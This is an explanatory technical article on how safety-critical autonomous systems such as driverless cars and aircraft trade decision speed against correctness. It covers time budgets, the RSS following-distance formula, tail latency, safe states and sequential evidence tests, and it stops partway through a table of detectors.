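# Speed versus correctness in safety-critical autonomous systems

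## What trading speed for correctness means

An automated system that can injure people, or cut off a service they depend on, needs a rule for how long to check before it acts. Checking longer can catch mistakes, but it can also delay a correct decision until it is useless. This tradeoff arises in driverless cars, aircraft, weapons and power grids.

A car is driving itself along a city street at 50 km/h when its sensors detect a possible pedestrian at the kerb. The signal is too weak to tell whether the shape is a child about to step out or a signpost and its shadow. The software can brake now or wait for another reading. Suppose a new reading comes every 100 milliseconds, the period that Yano and Azumi (2026) give in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* for the perception software in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car then travels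 about 1.4 metres for each extra reading the software waits for.

A car is a safety-critical system, which Stankovic and colleagues (1996), in *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems*, define as one whose incorrect operation can lead to loss of life or another catastrophe. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, put the usual allowance in transport at around one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 continuous years, with perhaps one per ten million hours for lesser fatal accidents such as a single-car crash. A car that makes ten judgements a second and gets one in a million wrong would make an error roughly every 28 hours. Most of those errors would do no harm, but they are frequent enough that "almost always right" is a weak claim about the car's safety.

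Latency is the time from an event to the system's response, including sensing, computing, communication and any step that waits for a person. The deadline is the latest moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. For example, if a car detects a shape at the kerb that could be a child, the deadline is the last moment at which braking would stop the car in time, even if the software is still analysing the shape.

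The decision can go wrong in three ways. Braking hard for a shadow is a false action, an automatic action where the situation called for none, and it may harm the driver behind. Never braking when the child steps out is a missed action. Braking for the child after the deadline is a late action. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a course on a method for finding hazards in control systems, also lists commands that come too early, stop too soon or last too long. Those matter in practice (a car can brake in time and then release the brakes before the child is clear), but most of the argument about speed concerns false, missed and late actions.

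Reducing one of the three errors can increase another. With a fixed amount of evidence, the designer can only choose how much a shape must look like a hazard before the car brakes. A lower threshold makes the car miss fewer children but brake for more shadows. Koopman and Wagner thought it extremely hard to get a pedestrian detector down to one serious miss per ten million hours without an unacceptable number of stops at empty crosswalks. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but designers must still choose a threshold. More evidence can reduce both false and missed actions, because another look may show whether a shape is a shadow or a child, but the time it takes raises the chance of a late action.

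### Real-time means predictably on time

Outside safety engineering, "real-time" mostly means quick. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and General Motors built a project, *Real-Time Computer Vision in Autonomous Vehicles*, around the confusion this causes. People who write vision software usually use the term to mean "real fast", but a vehicle system that has to pass certification must be predictable. In the engineering sense, as Stankovic and colleagues define it, a real-time system's correctness depends on both the logical result and the time at which the system produces it. A logically correct result can therefore be a failure if it arrives too late.

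*Real-Time Systems* (Kopetz, 1997), a standard textbook, classifies deadlines by the consequences of missing them. A deadline is soft if the result still has some use afterwards and firm if it has none. A firm deadline is hard if missing it could cause a catastrophe. Kopetz's example of a hard deadline is a level crossing, where the road signal has to turn red before the train arrives. The pedestrian case fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Braking too late to avoid a collision is still useful because it reduces the impact speed, but the deadline was meant to prevent the collision.

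Lateness can also turn a true observation into a false one. Kopetz gives the example of the observation "the traffic light is green", which is safe to act on for at most the length of the yellow phase. A car that acts on an older observation may enter the junction on red, even if its camera and image recognition worked correctly. Sensor readings of a moving child go out of date much faster. Yano and Azumi add that software often combines readings from several sensors, and that a laser scan and a camera image may describe different instants. The combined picture can therefore be wrong even when each reading is accurate.

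Predictability matters more than average speed because a single late response can cause an accident. Suppose two systems have a deadline of 300 milliseconds. The first answers in 40 milliseconds 99% of the time and in 900 milliseconds the other 1%, while the second always takes 200. The first is about four times faster on average, but it misses one deadline in every hundred and the second misses none. The first system's problem is its tail latency, the response time that it exceeds only in a small share of cases, such as the slowest 1%. A low average does not rule out high tail latency, as Vardanega (2014) warns students in *Real-Time Systems*. Kopetz explains that steady delay also helps because a control program can compensate for a delay that it knows in advance, but not for one that varies from cycle to cycle.

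An autonomous system can respond too late even when each of its programs meets its own deadline. In the Autoware set-up that Yano and Azumi describe, one branch of the software locates the car, with a 20-millisecond deadline, while another detects and tracks objects on a 100-millisecond timer. Both feed a planner, which feeds a control program that runs every 30 milliseconds. Data can wait at each junction for the next timer to fire, so checking each program against its own deadline does not bound the delay that matters, from the sensor to the brakes.

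Kopetz's ideal is a system that meets every deadline by design, under a stated peak load and a stated set of faults, without relying on probability. Current driving software falls short of that. The neural networks that recognise objects take varying amounts of time, and Liu, Dong and colleagues report in *Prophet* that the variation is considerable even when a single network runs alone. Crowded scenes take longer to process than empty ones, and programs that share a processor delay each other. Yano and Azumi conclude that a fixed worst-case figure would be far too pessimistic to design around, that the average is unsafe, and that adding a margin to the slowest measured run may still underestimate the true worst case. They favour estimating how likely the software is to exceed a given time and matching that likelihood to the failure rate that the safety goal allows. This approach is reasonable,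 but some deadlines will still be missed, so the vehicle needs a safe state to fall back to.

### The safe state

A safe state, if one exists, is a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. FAME's glossary entry *Safe state* (2025) reproduces the narrower definition from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard: an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. A safe state is also useful when nothing has failed but the system is unsure.

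Railways are the clearest example of a system that can trade speed for correctness. If the signalling system detects a failure, it can set every signal to red and stop the trains. Kopetz calls a system fail-safe when it has such a safe state and can reach it quickly. He notes that this is a property of the railway, not of the computer. An airliner in flight has no such state, however good its software is. On the railway, a separate device called a watchdog can also guard against a slow computer. The main computer sends it a message at regular intervals, and if one doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog forces the trains to stop. A slow computer then delays passengers without endangering them. In Kopetz's terms, timeliness becomes a matter of availability, the share of time in which the service works.

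The choice between acting and checking depends on whether stopping is safe. If it is, the system can stop on thin evidence and check carefully afterwards, without a deadline. An unnecessary stop interrupts service for some minutes. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its control system must keep providing at least a minimal service through a failure, which engineers call being fail-operational. Koopman and Wagner describe this requirement as working long enough to land at a diversion airport. Shutting the system down on a suspicion would itself be catastrophic, so aircraft rely heavily on redundant parts, each of which can shut itself down while the others carry on.

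Koopman and Wagner point out that a car can usually lose engine power without danger, but not while it is accelerating onto a motorway with no shoulder. An automated vehicle that cannot continue seeks what the standards call a minimal risk condition, in which it is stopped or parked. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that this condition may still carry more risk than people accept in a safe state. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe robotaxis that halted in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Stopping is still the right way to protect a pedestrian at the kerb, but it can lead to a death if it blocks an ambulance.

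A system can also lose the ability to reach a safe state. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid robot does not make it safe, because it may fall on someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats the ability to stop safely as dependent on the robot's current posture and motion. The emergency routine brings the robot safely to rest from some states but not others. If the robot spends half a second checking, it may enter a state where the routine no longer works, so even a rule of stopping when in doubt has to be applied in time.

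Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that some publications use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps working normally after a fault, and others for one that keeps working only until it reaches a safe stop. Readers should check which meaning a publication uses, because the two differ greatly in how long a vehicle can keep operating after a fault.

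### Three jobs for a person

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

A system may require a person to approve each action, and do nothing if the person doesn't respond. This guards well against false actions as long as the person actually checks, but it adds human delay to every decision, including the ones the machine had right. Approval therefore suits actions whose deadline is minutes away. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the second an approver might need to read a prompt and press a button. Kopetz observes that systems with response times in milliseconds leave no room for direct human intervention, even in critical situations.

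A person may instead watch the machine, which acts unless the person intervenes. The watcher's delay does no harm while the machine is right. When it is wrong, the watcher has to notice, understand and act before the deadline, and Koopman and Wagner list reasons to doubt that this will happen. People who rarely intervene lose the skill, and they get distracted or fall asleep. The machine may also be working within margins too tight for any human. In their example, an automated car follows the one ahead at a distance that is safe for a computer's reactions but too short for a person's, then returns control of the brakes to the driver just as the brake lights ahead come on, which even an attentive driver would struggle to handle.

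In the third arrangement, the machine runs by itself and a person helps only when it sends a request. Remote assistance for driverless cars works this way. A distant human gives advice, while the vehicle keeps control of its own steering and brakes. If nobody answers, the machine stays in its waiting state, so the arrangement is only as safe as that state. However quickly people answer, this kind of help also does little about high-confidence errors, such as classifying a child as a signpost, because the software doesn't request help when its confidence is high.

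### When the trade-off is real

Waiting improves correctness when the missing evidence does not exist yet. At the first reading, nobody knows whether the child will step off the kerb. The child's movement over the next half-second will provide a lot of evidence, which no processor can obtain sooner.

Computation can impose a similar limit. Software that tracks pedestrians usually uses its result from one camera frame to interpret the next. Amert, Yang and colleagues point out in *The Price of Schedulability in Cyclic Workloads* that the software must therefore process the frames one at a time. If frames arrive every 100 milliseconds and each takes 120 milliseconds to process, the tracker falls 20 milliseconds further behind with every frame and is a second late after 50 frames. Scheduling can't fix this while each frame has to wait for the previous one. The designer can let the tracker use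 an older result so that the processing of frames overlaps, which can shorten response time but may make the tracking less accurate.

Much of the delay in a real vehicle, however, can be removed without making the system less correct. Yano and Azumi describe methods that let programs share data in memory instead of copying it back and forth. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives another example, in which recording all of a test vehicle's data uses so much of the hardware's capacity that it can disturb the timing of the software under test. A better sensor can improve both speed and correctness, since one sharper reading may be enough where three were needed before. A faster computer can run a more accurate detector in the same time, or the same detector in less time.

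Faster hardware can halve the typical response time without speeding up the slowest 1% of responses. The chips that make large neural networks practical get their speed partly from caches and from many programs sharing one device, and Yano and Azumi count both among the reasons execution times vary so much. If the slowest responses were the ones missing the deadline, the upgrade adds very little safety to the car.

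## Working out how much time there is to act

Working backwards from the harm gives the deadline for acting. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) might first detect an obstacle when it is 25 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it can travel 11.2 metres before it must begin to brake. Covering that distance takes about 0.8 seconds. This is the time budget, the interval between the first usable sign of danger and the deadline. If the brakes respond after 1.3 seconds, the car has only 6.9 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

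Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write the stopping distance d as

d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a is the strongest braking and L is the latency from sensing to actuation. If d is the distance available, solving for L gives the time budget:

L = d/v − v/(2a)

The first term is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at a steady speed (1.8 seconds here), and the second is the time subtracted for braking (1.0 seconds). As speed rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so the budget falls quickly. At the same distance from the obstacle, the car has 1.5 seconds at 40 km/h and only 0.3 seconds at 60 km/h. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the budget at 50 km/h falls to 0.4 seconds. Slowing down early is often the easiest way to get more time to check.

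### Dividing the budget

Every step between the camera and the brakes uses part of the 0.8 seconds. The invented figures below show how a designer might divide that time.

| Step | Allowance | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 100 ms | Waiting for the next reading, if the obstacle appears just after the last one |
| Computing | 200 ms | Recognising and tracking the obstacle |
| Communication | 50 ms | Passing data between programs and computers |
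| Decision | 100 ms | Choosing to brake |
| Actuation | 150 ms | Building up pressure in the brakes |
| Left over | 200 ms | Waiting for more evidence |

With a new reading every 100 milliseconds, the time in the last row is enough for two more readings of the obstacle. At 60 km/h, the other rows alone add up to twice the budget, so the car could not stop in time even if it braked on the first reading.

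Response time includes moving data and waiting for it, but a common mistake is to count only the computing. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested ready-made driving models on a full-size car, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera image to finished plan. Of the six models they timed on board, five met the deadline on computing time alone, but only three met it when timed from the camera image. DriveVA computed for 1.03 seconds but typically took 1.50 seconds in all. The remaining time was spent converting and moving images, and waiting for a sampler that supplied a new frame every half-second. By the time the car was following one of DriveVA's plans, the image the plan was based on was typically 2.26 seconds old.

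Latency figures called "end-to-end" may also exclude the brakes. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, reports end-to-end latency on a real vehicle from perception to decision, without actuation. In remote driving, most measurements cover only the delay from the camera to the operator's screen. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) adds the delay from the operator's steering wheel to the vehicle's, and reports an average total of about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G networks, with steering making up as much as 60% of the total. In the braking example, half a second would use most of the available time before counting the operator's reaction time.

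### Keeping a safe distance from a moving car

A stationary obstacle is the easy case. A car ahead in traffic may brake at any moment, so the car behind has to keep enough distance in advance to have time to respond. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driving-technology company Mobileye and turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

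d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols, in slightly simplified notation, are:

- d: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v and u: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time, from the moment the front car starts to brake until the rear car does
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
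- b: the least braking the rear car applies after that
- B: the hardest the front car is assumed to brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. The formula allows for acceleration because the rear car may still be speeding up before it responds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that the rear car may do anything during the response time, and that accelerating as hard as possible is the worst case.

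Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a at 2, b at 7 and B at 8 m/s². The rear car would need a gap of 1.7 metres if it responded instantly, 11.0 metres if it took half a second, and 20.9 metres if it took a full second. The second half-second adds 9.9 metres, although the car would cover only 6.9 metres in that time at a steady 50 km/h. The other 3 metres come from the assumed acceleration, which makes the car travel further and then brake from a higher speed.

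*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that cars following these rules do not collide, provided its assumptions hold. If the front car brakes harder than B, or the rear car takes longer than ρ to respond, the distance may be too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very cautious B also has a drawback. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as standing still, and the half-second gap in the example would grow from 11 to 23 metres. They want regulators to set such values, since a car cannot measure how hard the one ahead is able to brake. Engineers can, however, measure the response time of their own vehicle.

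### Which response time to plan for

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) measured ρ for a car that can plan its path on board or hand the planning to a server over a wireless network. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed how long the car took to react, over 500 runs. Both sets of reaction times had a clear peak, but the researchers planned for the 99th percentile, which only 1% of responses exceed. It was 0.319 seconds with on-board planning and 0.450 seconds with the server. In the following-distance example above, using the server would add about 2.5 metres to the gap.

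If the formula had used the average response time, a large share of responses, perhaps half, would have been slower than it assumed. Slow responses are also more common in dense traffic, where the car is most likely to need its brakes.

The 99th percentile is still a fairly weak standard. At ten cycles a second, the car exceeds it once every ten seconds on average. Dehler and colleagues accept this because the next cycle starts 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be on time. That is reasonable if slow cycles are isolated, but a crowded junction could slow many in a row. The estimate is also rough, because only about five of the 500 runs lie beyond the 99th percentile.

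*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile of response time for safety-critical tasks, which at ten cycles a second would still allow 36 slow responses an hour. It doesn't use a stricter percentile because estimating rarer delays takes more samples, which could lengthen a test run from about a day to weeks. Calculating the longest delay instead is also difficult. Yano and Azumi note that the standard methods for bounding end-to-end delay assume that worst-case running times are well known, and mostly leave out processors other than the CPU.

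The percentile should cover the whole chain, because a fast step can make up for a slow one. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) measures it this way. It also warns about a method that improves the figure by skipping tasks when the computer is overloaded. The remaining tasks finish sooner, but later steps may then have to act on old data.

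A car can also apply the formula while driving. In Dehler and colleagues' system, the car uses the server only while the gap is safe for a 0.450-second response. If the gap becomes too short for that, the car readies its on-board planner, and it switches over when the gap is barely long enough for the on-board response plus the 0.054 seconds that switching takes. In eight drives on public roads, the gap recovered without a switch seven times, and the car had its planner ready before a switch six times. Another four times the gap closed so quickly that the car had no chance to prepare. The road tests also exposed a limit of the simulation, which had left out the time for sensors and object detection. With those included, the on-board response time rose to about 0.49 seconds. (The researchers then added another 0.3 seconds to provoke more critical situations.)

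### Why the cost of delay can jump

In the braking example, impact speed rises fastest just after the deadline, because it grows with the square root of the delay. A car that brakes 0.01 seconds late hits the obstacle at 5 km/h. At 0.1 seconds late it hits at 16 km/h, and at 0.25 seconds it hits at 25 km/h, half its original speed. It hits at the full 50 km/h if it brakes one second late.

Steering can fail even more abruptly because each correction depends on the result of the last. Suppose a car drifts left and its software steers right. If the software uses an old position reading, it keeps steering right after the car has returned to the middle of the lane, and the car drifts out on the other side. These swings die away when the delay is short, but each can be larger than the one before when the delay is longer.

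Weng and Yun found a sharp drop of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car using one camera, and they delayed each new command while the previous one stayed in force. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed 92–100% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds, collisions jumped. One version of the network went from about 10 lane crossings per run to 67, although it still finished 11 of its 12 routes. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed 0–8% of routes and collided on 83–100% of them.

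The drop is too large to be chance, but the exact delay at which it occurs is uncertain. Each configuration had 12 runs across two simulated towns, so the 8% is a single completed route. At delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the researchers also lengthened the control period to match the delay, so the network gave commands less often as well as later. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

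A car can sometimes tolerate more than 100 to 200 milliseconds of delay. Huang and colleagues delayed one model's plans on a real car driving at no more than 14 km/h. The car completed all six trips with 0.5 or 1.0 seconds of extra delay, but the safety driver had to take over on both trips with 2.0 seconds. The low speed helped, and so did a separate controller, which followed the model's planned path using the car's current position. Weng and Yun's network instead gave steering and pedal commands directly.

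In simulator tests, Huang and colleagues froze the camera image for up to 3 seconds at a time while the model kept planning with up-to-date speed and position, and collisions stayed close to normal. When they instead repeated the last command each time a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, the car collided on 80–90% of routes. A second model took 1.02 seconds per plan, longer than any deadline in the test, so every plan came too late to use and the car never left the start.

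Within these limits, the designer can allow more time for decisions where accuracy matters most. Weng and Yun's network ran faster on smaller images but drove through more red lights, because traffic lights are small. They tried using full-size images only near the lights, which took 100 milliseconds per decision, and smaller images elsewhere, which took 50. Over 12 runs the car ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 when it used small images throughout, and had no collisions. With full-size images throughout, it ran 14 red lights but collided on one run and failed to finish one. Switching required knowing the exact distance to each light, which a real car would have to get from a map.

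### A scale from flight testing

Test pilots use a similar calculation for dives. The US Air Force adopted it after an F-22 fighter crashed in 2009 while pulling out of a supersonic dive, killing the test pilot David Cooley. In *Time Safety Margin*, Gray (2016) recalls that even very experienced colleagues had not realised how much height such a recovery needs. Pulling out of a vertical dive at 1.6 times the speed of sound takes about 13,000 feet, even at nine times the force of gravity.

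The new method asks how long an aircraft could continue at the worst point of its dive before the planned recovery would no longer save it. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, treat this as equivalent to available reaction time, the time left before even a correct manoeuvre can no longer prevent a collision. The flight-test scale is:

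| Available reaction time | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Routine |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Low risk, with extra training and planning |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | Medium risk |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | High risk |
| Under 1.5 seconds | High risk, and needs a well-tested automatic recovery system |

The three lower boundaries came from earlier tests of automatic ground collision avoidance and reflect how fast pilots react. The Air Force chose 8 seconds after looking at existing training programmes. Gray describes a small test of the 4-second boundary in which qualified fighter pilots flew practice weapons deliveries in a T-38 jet. They were uncomfortable at 4 seconds, and none let the margin fall below 3. He cautions that risk changes smoothly, so 7.9 seconds is probably no more dangerous than 8.1.

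The scale attaches a probability of hitting the ground to each level of risk (one in 1,000 for high risk), but LeClair and colleagues call these figures "by no means validated statistically". The times also assume attentive test crews who have planned the manoeuvre, so most civilian pilots would need more time. The scale is a reasonable starting point for aircraft, but its boundaries should not be applied to cars without new evidence.

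A small error in the inputs can also remove most of the margin. Gray describes a dive planned with 8 seconds to spare but flown 10 degrees too steep. The pilot still has 6.6 seconds if the planned angle was 70 degrees, but only 1.4 seconds if it was 5 degrees, because the error then roughly triples the rate of descent.

The margin can shrink faster than time passes. In a split-S, the pilot rolls upside down and pulls into a dive that keeps getting steeper. Each second of delay uses up height and also increases the height needed to recover, so a margin of 8 seconds can be gone after a few seconds of waiting. Gray solves this by calculating the margin that would remain after each possible delay, adding the delay, and planning for the smallest total.

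## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

The time budget sets how long a system can wait, but the best moment to act may come earlier. In the braking example the car had time for two more readings. To weigh the lower chance of a wrong decision against the higher chance of a late one, a designer can multiply the probability of each error by the harm it does and add up the results:

expected cost = P(false) × harm(false) + P(missed) × harm(missed) + P(late) × harm(late)

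All three probabilities change with the waiting time. The table uses invented figures for a faint shape at the kerb, which usually turns out to be harmless. Braking unnecessarily has a penalty of 1, and never braking for a real pedestrian has a penalty of 100. Braking late has a penalty of 60 rather than 100 because the car still loses some speed before it hits the pedestrian.

| Extra wait | False action | Missed action | Late action | Expected cost |
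|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 s | 4% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 s | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 s | 1% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.66 |

The best wait here is 0.2 seconds, though 0.1 is nearly as good. Waiting 0.3 seconds halves the false and missed actions again, but late actions then account for most of the loss. Because response times vary, some actions come late even when the wait is within the time budget.

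A fixed wait wastes time when the first reading is already clear. A better rule is to compare stopping with continuing after every reading. In *CC-AOS* (2026), which presents a way to learn such rules from data, stopping now risks a wrong decision, while continuing incurs a penalty but keeps the option of deciding later.

### Whether the action can be undone

When there is no time for another reading, the system should act if the probability of a real hazard exceeds C/D, where C is the cost of acting, whether or not the hazard is real, and D is the cost of failing to act if it is. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, give the example of a printing business whose presses jam in strong shaking, which causes $1,000 of damage. An orderly shutdown costs $200 in lost work, so the business should shut down its presses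 whenever the chance of damaging shaking is above 20%.

An action that is easy to undo usually has a low C, so it needs little evidence. Suppose a collision does 1,000 units of harm and needless emergency braking does 50, since the car behind may crash. Emergency braking is worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above 5%. Needlessly easing off the accelerator does perhaps 1 unit of harm, so even if easing off prevents only a fifth of the harm from a collision, it is worthwhile above 0.5%.

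Reversibility also changes the value of waiting. A car that slows down can keep watching and speed up again if the shape turns out to be a signpost. After an irreversible action, better evidence comes too late to help, so the system should require a probability above C/D while useful readings are still arriving. Designers built waits of this kind into defibrillators and into Uber's test cars, which had a one-second delay. Not acting can also be irreversible, and as the deadline approaches, waiting loses its value and the required probability falls back to C/D.

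### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a rule for deciding between two explanations while the evidence is still coming in. The sequential probability ratio test was first used for quality control in factories. For the car, it works as follows:

1. Choose the false-action rate α that is acceptable on an empty road, and the missed-action rate β that is acceptable when a pedestrian is there.
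2. For each camera frame, work out how much more probable that frame would be with a pedestrian than without one. This is the likelihood ratio.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio and add it to a running total. The unit is the nat. Frames that suggest a pedestrian push the total up, and frames that suggest an empty road push it down.
4. Brake if the total reaches the upper threshold, ln((1 − β)/α). Dismiss the shape if it falls to the lower threshold, ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, take another frame.

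Suppose the camera delivers 10 frames per second and each frame of a real pedestrian adds 1.5 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The designer sets β at 0.001. If α is 1 in 100, the upper threshold is 4.6 nats, and four average frames are enough to reach it. If α is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 9.2 nats and the car needs seven. The stricter setting adds about 0.3 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 9 metres.

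A hundredfold cut in false alarms delays braking by about 0.3 seconds, which is a fairly small delay if the car has 9 metres to spare. Each further tenfold cut requires another 2.3 nats of evidence, which takes about 0.15 seconds to gather. The missed-action rate hardly affects how soon the car brakes. It sets the lower threshold, −6.9 nats here, and therefore how long the car takes to decide that the road is empty.

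Even with a false-action rate of 1 in 100, most braking may be unnecessary. If only one suspicious shape in 1,000 is a pedestrian, the car will brake for that one and for about ten of the other 999, so only about 9% of its stops will be needed. At the stricter setting, about 91% will be. Whether 9% is good enough depends on C/D. It is ample if a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, but too low if a collision is only five times as bad.

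Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test. For example, if the evidence from each frame follows a bell curve, a test with a fixed number of frames needs 10 to achieve error rates of 1 in 100, while Wald's needs about four on average.

With the same bell curve, though, the test would still be undecided after seven frames for roughly 8% of real pedestrians. The basic test has no maximum length, so the average time to a decision can be good even when some decisions take much longer, just as with computing time.

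### Correlated frames and hard deadlines

Wald's arithmetic depends on each frame adding independent evidence. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) notes that the test is optimal when observations are independent and come from the same distribution. For other data, the test is guaranteed only to approach the best possible performance as it gathers more evidence. Camera frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, because a shadow that looks like a child in one frame will probably look like a child in the next.

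In the extreme case, every frame repeats the first. If that first frame is even slight evidence of a pedestrian, the total eventually passes any threshold. With the bell curve used above, this happens on 19% of empty roads, although the test was designed to allow only 1%. Raising the threshold makes the car brake later but no more accurately. Real frames fall somewhere between repetition and independence. The software can correct for this by calculating the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of frames, so that a near-copy adds almost nothing, but it then has to learn how frames depend on one another.

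Wald's thresholds stay the same however long the test has run, so they are not the best choice when there is a hard deadline. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) shows that if the number of observations is capped, the best thresholds depend on how many the test has already used. They can be found by working backwards from the last frame, where the car has to choose and brakes if the probability exceeds C/D. One frame earlier, it compares the expected loss from choosing now with the expected loss from seeing one more frame and then choosing. Repeating this back to the first frame gives a pair of thresholds for each frame, and the two typically get closer together as the deadline approaches.

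How much evidence to require depends on what the designer rewards. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test that aims only to detect an effect by the deadline, with no credit for being early. For bell-curve data, the best such test never reaches a decision before the deadline, because a later reading could always be extreme enough to reverse it. With yes-or-no readings, an early run of yeses can settle the result sooner. A designer who wants early braking has to reward it explicitly, for instance by assigning a value to the lower impact speed or the gentler stop.

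The system also needs a default for when the evidence is still unclear at the deadline. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) tests alarms for conversations and AI-agent tasks that are going wrong, and counts no alarm by the deadline as a prediction that all is well. In a car, that default would mean failing to act whenever the pedestrian was real but the system was still undecided, so braking is the better default wherever stopping is safe.

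Many designers will be reluctant to assign a numerical penalty to a missed pedestrian. They can instead set a limit on the share of pedestrians missed. *Primal--Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) trains a stopping rule to catch a required share of real cases within a cost limit. In simulations, the rule came close to the best possible one. A limit on misses still implies a penalty for each one, but it is easier to state in a safety requirement and to check afterwards.

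### Voting among redundant channels

A second sensor can supply evidence that would otherwise take more frames. Suppose a car has several detection channels, each with its own sensor and computer. Each channel gives a false alarm on 1% of empty roads and misses 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many channels must agree before the car brakes:

| Brakes when a pedestrian is reported by | False actions | Missed actions |
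|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel reduces both by a factor of more than 30. Voting needs no extra frames if the channels run in parallel, but a system that requires both of two channels to agree has to wait for the slower one. With three channels, the car can brake as soon as the fastest two agree, so one slow computer doesn't delay it.

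Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors come from a shared fault, such as low sun that blinds every camera at once. Each channel on its own is as reliable as before, but the combinations are not:

| Brakes when a pedestrian is reported by | False actions | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Both of two | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |

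The two-of-three error rate is four times what it was. Adding more channels would barely help, because the shared fault alone produces a 0.1% error rate. Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, share fewer faults, but redundancy can still fail to prevent an error, as it did on Qantas Flight 72.

Real detectors can share far more than a tenth of their errors. In *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues (2023) tested seven neural networks that use microphones and ground-vibration sensors to detect a particular type of vehicle. Each network missed between 12% and 42% of the vehicles. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have missed the same vehicle in about one in 33,000 samples. They all missed it in 32 of 600 samples (5.3%), nearly 1,800 times as often.

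Raising the alarm when any one of the seven networks detected a target also caused false alarms on 12% of the samples without one. Requiring two networks to agree cut false alarms to 3.4% but raised misses to 8.2%. Three well-chosen networks, any one of which could raise the alarm, did slightly better, with 3.1% false alarms and 8.0% misses. Anyone relying on a vote should measure how often the channels fail together, since this is hard to predict from their separate error rates.

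### Choosing which checks to run before the deadline

A small computer may have to run its detectors one after another, so each one adds delay. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) shows how to order them. The paper considers a vehicle that repeatedly checks that the path ahead is clear and stops if any detector reports a hazard. A detector that reports a clear path also gives the probability that it is wrong, and the computer keeps running detectors until the product of these probabilities is low enough. If that doesn't happen by the deadline, an emergency routine takes over.

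Each detector has a worst-case uncertainty, which it never exceeds, and a lower one that it achieves in typical conditions. Take three detectors modelled on the paper's example:

| Detector | Running time | Worst-case uncertainty | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 ms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 3 ms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Slow | 4 ms | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

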